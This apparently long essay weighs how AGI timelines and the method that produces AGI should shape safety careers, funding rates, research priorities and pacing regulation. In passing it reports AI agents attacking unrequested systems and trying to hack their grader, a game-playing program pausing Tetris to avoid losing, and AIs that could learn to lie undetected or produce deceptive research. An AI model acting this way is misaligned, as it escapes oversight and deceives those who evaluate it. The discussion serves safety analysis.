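However, the calculation assumes that, without the degree, she would be as effective in her first two years as in later ones. New employees seldom are, and a junior official may have no influence over decisions made in 2027. If she would do less than about 40% as much good per year in those two years as she would later, the degree is again the better choice. Her decision therefore depends at least as much on what job she can get as on when AGI arrives.

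A student with an offer from a team already working on urgent problems should probably take it, and return to university later if AGI is slow to arrive. A student who would otherwise spend the year applying gives up little by studying. Many students can also do research or organise others while they study, so the choice is less stark than the example suggests. For someone still at school, Delaney recommends focusing on later dates whatever her forecast.

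### A funder's spending rate

Funders have to choose both which arrival date to aim at and when to spend, and the two choices are easy to confuse. A funder who aims at 2035 might spend most of her money now, because the organisations and experts she wants by then take years to develop.

Early models gave different answers for how fast funders should spend their capital on AI safety. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* found that the best rate stayed below 5% of capital a year even if AGI was close, though its author said the model was not correct. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, recommended at least 5% a year, and up to 35% in some cases. At the time, funders were spending at most 3%.

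The current dispute is about whether to save money for the intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money then. Investments might grow 10 to 100 times by that point, and donors could pay AI systems to do safety research, which would remove today's main obstacle, the shortage of people to hire. MacAskill and Davidson think the case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that giving large sums well may require slow learning from experience that AI labour could not speed up.

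Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give away only 5% of her budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, thinks 30 to 50% would be better. That would mean spending about 10 to 18% of the remaining money each year, counting from mid-2026 and ignoring investment growth, compared with about 1.5% a year under MacAskill's estimate.

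Manifund's main argument is that a donor's share of total funding shrinks if she waits to give. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of all the funding this year. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI stock will also have grown tenfold, and her $10 billion might be 1% of the trillion dollars they give that year. If her influence depends on her share, she loses almost all of it by waiting.

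The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about shares, which implies that the trillion dollars would do no more good in total than this year's $2 billion. That could be true if the later money arrives after the important decisions, or if there are only a few good projects to pay for, but it would be false if money could buy millions of competent AI researchers while the outcome was still undecided.

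Manifund also doubts that people would still be in charge by then, and thinks that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to make itself safe is close to letting it take over. This objection applies most strongly to donors who would let AI both choose and carry out the projects.

Some opportunities will certainly disappear. The essay *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, such as early influence on political campaigns or years for a new organisation to earn trust. It also argues that large new funders will probably expand existing organisations, so a small donor who starts one now may determine where much larger sums go later.

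Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest established funder and has chosen to speed up. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It explains that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. One Coefficient Giving team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others spread their work across different dates, which seems sensible for a funder of its size.

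Small donors have little reason to wait. A reasonable policy for a large donor is to pay now for whatever takes years to build and keep a reserve for AI labour in case it proves as useful as MacAskill hopes. Manifund's 30 to 50% by the end of 2029 fits that policy better than 5%, because a donor who has given almost nothing by then will have little experience of giving well.

The reserve is risky if it consists mostly of AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the value or revenue of the leading AI companies will fall by about 80% within two years. One commenter on his draft cited an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Several of the largest safety funders probably depend heavily on AI companies for their wealth. A crash would probably mean AGI was further away, so these funders would lose most of their money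 when they had many more years of work to fund. Another commenter suggested this might not matter much, because funding would be worth less in such a world. That may be right for emergency work aimed at 2027, but a donor saving for 2035 should keep a good part of her reserve outside AI.

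## Which safety work still applies if the method changes

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that people might build AGI by scaling up and refining existing techniques, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI, and the work of getting it to do what people want "prosaic alignment". If prosaic AGI is possible, safety researchers already know roughly what kind of system they will have to make safe, so they have no reason to wait.

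Christiano said only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, but he still thought it should probably be the largest subject in alignment research. One reason was that early AGI is more likely to be prosaic, and he guessed that an hour of safety work was perhaps ten times as important if AGI came within 15 years. Likewise, in the running example, the weight of present methods rises from 50% to about 70% if AGI arrives by 2032.

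He also thought most ideas for alignment depend only weakly on the details of the system. Even when the details matter, if researchers work on the most likely design, and its probability is *p*, knowing the design in advance could multiply the value of their work by at most 1/*p*. For an AGI that arrives by 2032, this limit is 1/0.70, or about 1.4. For one that arrives between 2032 and 2040, the most likely path is new methods within deep learning, at 47%, so the limit is about 2.1. But that path covers many possible designs, and researchers can't work on one that nobody has described yet, so not knowing the design matters more in the later period than this figure suggests.

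Safety work has outlived a change of method before. In 2017, Christiano and his colleagues used people's judgements to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. The first GPT model did not yet exist, but laboratories later used the same technique to make LLMs follow instructions. Both kinds of system used deep learning, however, so this is weak evidence that safety work would carry over to methods outside it.

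Some researchers told Christiano that prosaic AGI could never be made safe. He answered that this would be extremely important to know, because developers would probably need strong evidence of it before they agreed to slow down or try something else.

### Preparing for a method that doesn't work yet

Byrnes, who expects a brain-like method to replace LLMs, has different priorities. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects at most two years to pass between the method looking irrelevant and superintelligence arriving. Developers would probably never sell an early version, because they could spend the same time making it much better. They might not use one for their own work either. Without experience of weaker versions in ordinary use, safety researchers would have to do most of their work while the method was still good only for toy demonstrations. That work includes planning how to test such a system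 in isolation.

A careful developer could slow the process down, but only if it had a long lead and kept its work secret. Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best. Greenblatt expects a longer transition, perhaps of a few years, that starts on large clusters. Even a few years is a short time to build a research field from nothing, so Byrnes's advice to start early still makes sense if Greenblatt is right.

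The sequel, *Foom & Doom 2*, explains why Byrnes expects methods that work on LLMs to fail on a brain-like system. An LLM gets most of its abilities by imitating human text, and it picks up much of people's ordinary decency at the same time. Later training only has to favour some of these habits over others. To illustrate this, Byrnes makes up figures for the chance that a model proves a certain hard theorem:

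- 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training;
- 0.1% after it has learned to predict text;
- 1% after training on human or AI feedback;
- 30% after practice on problems that a computer can check.

In this example, learning to predict text raises the chance by a factor of 10⁴⁷, and all the later training raises it by a factor of 300.

A brain-like system would not imitate people in this way. If it watched someone queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but it would have no desire to fit in. Its desires would come from a reward function, the code that scores what it does. Such code is easy to get wrong. One game-playing program, for example, paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

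Developers might replace the code with a second network trained on people's judgements of good and bad behaviour, as they do for LLMs. Byrnes thinks this works for LLMs only because it changes them so little. A system that learned all its behaviour from that network's scores would look for ways to score well without behaving well, and penalties for lying could teach it to lie without getting caught.

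Greenblatt, commenting on the essay, expects developers to build LLMs into any new system. He thinks interpretability (tools for inspecting a system), control (safeguards that should work even if an AI has bad goals) and training on human feedback would all transfer. He is probably right about the first two. Training on human feedback is less likely to transfer, because it has worked on models that already had mostly human habits.

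Byrnes's research is an example of safety work people can do in advance. He studies the instincts that make people care about each other and follow norms. He thinks they amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code in the brain's reward function, though nobody knows what those lines are. Researchers can look for them without having a brain-like AI to experiment on. They also don't need to discover how the cortex learns, which Byrnes hopes nobody will do until there is a much better safety plan.

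### Whether present methods are unusually safe

Forethought makes a milder version of the same point. An LLM learns what people value from the large amount of human writing it is trained on, which makes it easier to train to act on those values. A system trained only to win strategy games such as StarCraft would be much harder to teach. This is an argument for AGI arriving early, because an early AGI would probably be an LLM.

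Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI takeover is 20% if AGI comes from present methods and 50% if it comes from either of the other paths. In the running example, present methods produce the first AGI in about 70% of the cases where it arrives by 2032, but only 38% of those where it arrives in the following eight years. The average risk is about 29% for the earlier period and about 39% for the later one. Waiting would have to reduce the risk by about ten percentage points in other ways to offset this increase, and Taylor and MacAskill think it probably would.

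LLMs may also become less safe as their training changes. Byrnes worries about training on problems that a computer can check, because it rewards success by any means, including cheating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. If those agents began as ordinary LLMs, learning from human text was not enough to make them behave well. But the incident doesn't show how much worse a system that had never learned from human text would have behaved.

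If human text makes AI safer, developers could stay with LLMs, but Byrnes doesn't think this would help. He expects that turning LLMs into AGI would require developers to rely much more on rewards and let the models keep learning, which would remove what makes today's models behave well. He also expects LLMs that became AGI to invent the more dangerous method themselves. But his first objection is about choices developers have not yet made. They could measure how much each new kind of training damages a model's honesty, and accept slower progress where the damage is large.

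### What carries over to each path

The table gives rough judgements about six kinds of safety work. Interpretability means working out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. Theory of agency is the mathematical study of how a system with goals reasons and chooses.

| Kind of work | Present methods | New methods within deep learning | Methods outside deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Applies directly | The tools mostly carry over, because there are still layers and weights to inspect. Findings about particular models don't. | Uncertain. A brain-like system would have internal signals to record, but their meaning could change as it learned. |
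| Training for good character | Works fairly well, because models start from human text | Depends on how much the system learns from people. A model that learned mainly from video would have less to build on. | Poor, if Byrnes is right. Developers would need a reward function that made the system care about people. |
| Capability testing | Applies directly | Mostly carries over, because a test of what a system can do needn't depend on how it works. New abilities need new tests. | Weaker. A system that keeps learning could fail a test and master the task a week later. |
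| Theory of agency | Few practical uses so far | More useful if the system makes explicit plans | Possibly the most useful, because it assumes no particular design, but hard to check in advance |
| Security | Applies directly, mainly to protect the weights from theft | Applies directly | Still needed, but a thief might want only the algorithm, because training would be cheap |
| Regulation | Rules that count compute can work | They still work if the method needs large data centres | They may miss the method entirely. Liability for harm still applies. |

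Continual learning would also make it much harder for a weaker, trusted AI to check a stronger one's decisions. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A supervisor could not judge any one of its decisions without learning most of what it had learned, so checking one decision in a thousand would take nearly as much work as checking them all. An LLM modified to keep learning on the job would pose the same problem.

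Very few people working on AI safety prepare for AGI that comes from anything other than LLMs. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance expected LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence. When he looked through an alignment research forum, he scrolled through 20 posts before he found one that didn't depend on this assumption. Yet in the running example, the other two paths account for most of the cases where AGI arrives between 2032 and 2040.

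If the imbalance is anywhere near as large as Byrnes thinks, an extra researcher could well do more good on the neglected paths, particularly if she has no access to the leading companies' models. She would need something specific to work on, such as the neuroscience of social instincts or LeCun's published plan for world models. But the imbalance is smaller than it looks, because work on LLMs often helps with other deep learning systems too.

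### Rules and campaigns aimed at LLMs

Legal limits on AI often apply only to training runs above a certain size, because large runs are few and hard to hide. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a law covers all runs of at least that size. After two years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, the same capability needs 10²⁶/3², or about 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10× a year, it needs 10²⁴, a hundredth of the legal threshold.

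The law would still cover the most capable LLMs as long as developers kept making their training runs larger. It would miss developers who later reach the same capabilities with less compute. At Scher's median rate of catch-up progress, 16× a year, the compute needed falls to 4 × 10²³ FLOP in two years. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would then cover more and more small developers and harmless models.

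Even so, the need for compute gives governments and companies some time to strengthen their defences against the capability. A group that could afford only 10²⁴ FLOP would have to wait two years for it if the compute required fell by a factor of 10 each year, and just over four years if it fell by a factor of 3.

A new method could remove this delay. Byrnes estimates that training a brain-like system takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is already 5,000 times below the threshold in the example. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it once the method is known. Knowing where all the large data centres were, and what code they ran, would help governments only slightly.

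Greenblatt's scenario is less bleak for regulators. If the first version were a thousand times less efficient, it would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover it, though one of 10²⁶ would not, and few groups could afford to train it. Regulators might then have a year or more before the method became cheap. A low threshold is therefore worth having even for someone who expects LLMs to fail, though it would not help if Byrnes is right about how much compute the method needs.

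Stopping the research itself would be much harder. Byrnes thinks progress towards AGI depends mostly on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. He considers a ban on such work too unlikely to be worth discussing. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and courts found the restrictions unconstitutional.

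Byrnes also worries that campaigns against LLMs help the people trying to replace them. A researcher with a rival method can tell campaigners that she dislikes LLMs too, and present her work as a safer alternative. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it in terms such as "robustness" or "controllability". He believes they are generally sincere but mistaken. A more controllable method could still be dangerous if it were also far more capable.

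Campaigners could instead warn about AGI in general, whatever the method, but as Byrnes acknowledges, people did that for decades and hardly anyone listened until they could point to LLMs. A campaign can use LLMs as its example and still ask for rules that cover any system with the same abilities. It should be especially wary of endorsing a technique just because it is not an LLM.

### Limits on research itself

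In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if it becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now. The statement, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, explains that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

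*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed. This goal could apply to any method, but the tools for reaching it might not.

Amodei's reason for wanting more time applies mainly to current methods. In his September essay, he says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the models of the time would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He argues that current models are similar enough to dangerous ones to teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If AGI comes from a brain-like method instead, an extra year of studying LLMs would be worth much less, though an extra year of neuroscience and theory would still be valuable.

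In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will begin with its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time.

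Members of the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time such measures would gain. The first three rows come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the last from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
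| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| A limit of 15% on the share of compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about a year for the intelligence explosion |

Gould and Bostock (2026) get a similar result for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they use the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. They say the delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. By Amodei's standard of a year or two, the waiting period is too short to make a large difference.

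The 15% limit would gain more time because it affects experiments as well as AI assistants. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that spent 64% of its compute on capabilities research would have to move most of that share to customers and safety work. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) tentatively favours combining the two measures, because a compute limit takes effect immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

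Both measures need some way of checking that companies comply. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all limits on AI research require auditors to account for a company's compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This seems workable when the forbidden work needs thousands of chips, but it would not work for a brain-like method that needed only ten.

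A limit on research compute might even encourage the search for such a method, because researchers who could no longer get enough chips for large LLM experiments might turn to ideas they could test with less compute. The new method could then arrive sooner, although researchers would also have weaker LLMs to help them find it. Nobody seems to have estimated which effect would be larger.

Evaluators inside companies are more useful if the method changes, because they can ask about any project, however little compute it uses. They would still miss small groups elsewhere, but liability for harm covers those groups. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for careless harm even if they follow all the new rules. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter someone who doesn't believe her system is dangerous,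 and a court could not repair the damage from an AI takeover.

Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, with an international agreement, because he doubts that anyone will know how to make superintelligence safe within a year or two. A new method could appear during a slowdown of many years, so the agreement would need a way to add new kinds of research to its rules, and governments would need experts who follow work outside the large companies.

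### Handing unfinished research to AI

The 2025 essay *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that long projects are worth starting even if AGI is expected within a year or two. AI may soon do much of the research on alignment, and people will have to tell it what to work on. If they have a half-finished theory, they can ask the AI to continue it in a definite direction. Otherwise they must rely more on the AI's judgement about which ideas are promising. This argument would hold even for someone certain that AGI will come soon, and it applies especially to the theory of agency, which people might need decades to finish alone.

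The plan depends on the AIs that do the research being trustworthy. An AI with bad goals has no reason to help people correct them, and might produce work that looks convincing but is wrong. Byrnes points out that people are often impressed by wrong ideas about alignment. If they can't recognise a good theory, they can't safely ask an untrustworthy AI to finish one.

Computer-checked proofs solve part of this problem. Claude helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people could accept it without trusting Claude because a computer had checked every step. AI could prove theorems about agents in the same way, but a computer cannot check whether a mathematical definition of "honesty" means what people wanted it to mean. Researchers with little time should therefore work on definitions and precise statements of the open problems. One commenter on the essay suggests leaving projects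 that need a lot of engineering until AI can do that part cheaply.

Another commenter thinks short timelines still reduce the value of long-term research by a factor of about ten, because it takes time away from urgent work and might point AI in the wrong direction. We can apply this estimate to the earlier choice between a monitoring method and three years of theory. The theory was worth 1.2 units of risk reduction in the 2035 case and nothing in the 2027 case. If AI could use the unfinished work to achieve a tenth as much in the 2027 case, the theory's total value would rise from 0.46 to 0.46 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 0.51. A monitoring method that keeps half its effect until 2035 is worth 0.59, so handing work to AI makes theory a somewhat better choice but isn't enough by itself to put it ahead.

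Someone also has to give the AI enough compute. Commenters disagree about whether this requires the support of company leaders. Researchers can already use publicly available models for their own projects, but companies might keep the best models and most of their chips for themselves. So a theorist who wants AI to continue her work should explain it well enough to persuade people at those companies, as well as the few specialists who already follow it.

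Byrnes rejects waiting for a brain-like AI to do this research. He thinks that by the time such an AI could help with alignment, it could much more easily invent superintelligence. He doesn't object to help from LLMs, which he considers basically safe. A researcher who shares his forecast should start giving LLMs her unfinished problems now, while she can still check the answers and before a brain-like system exists.
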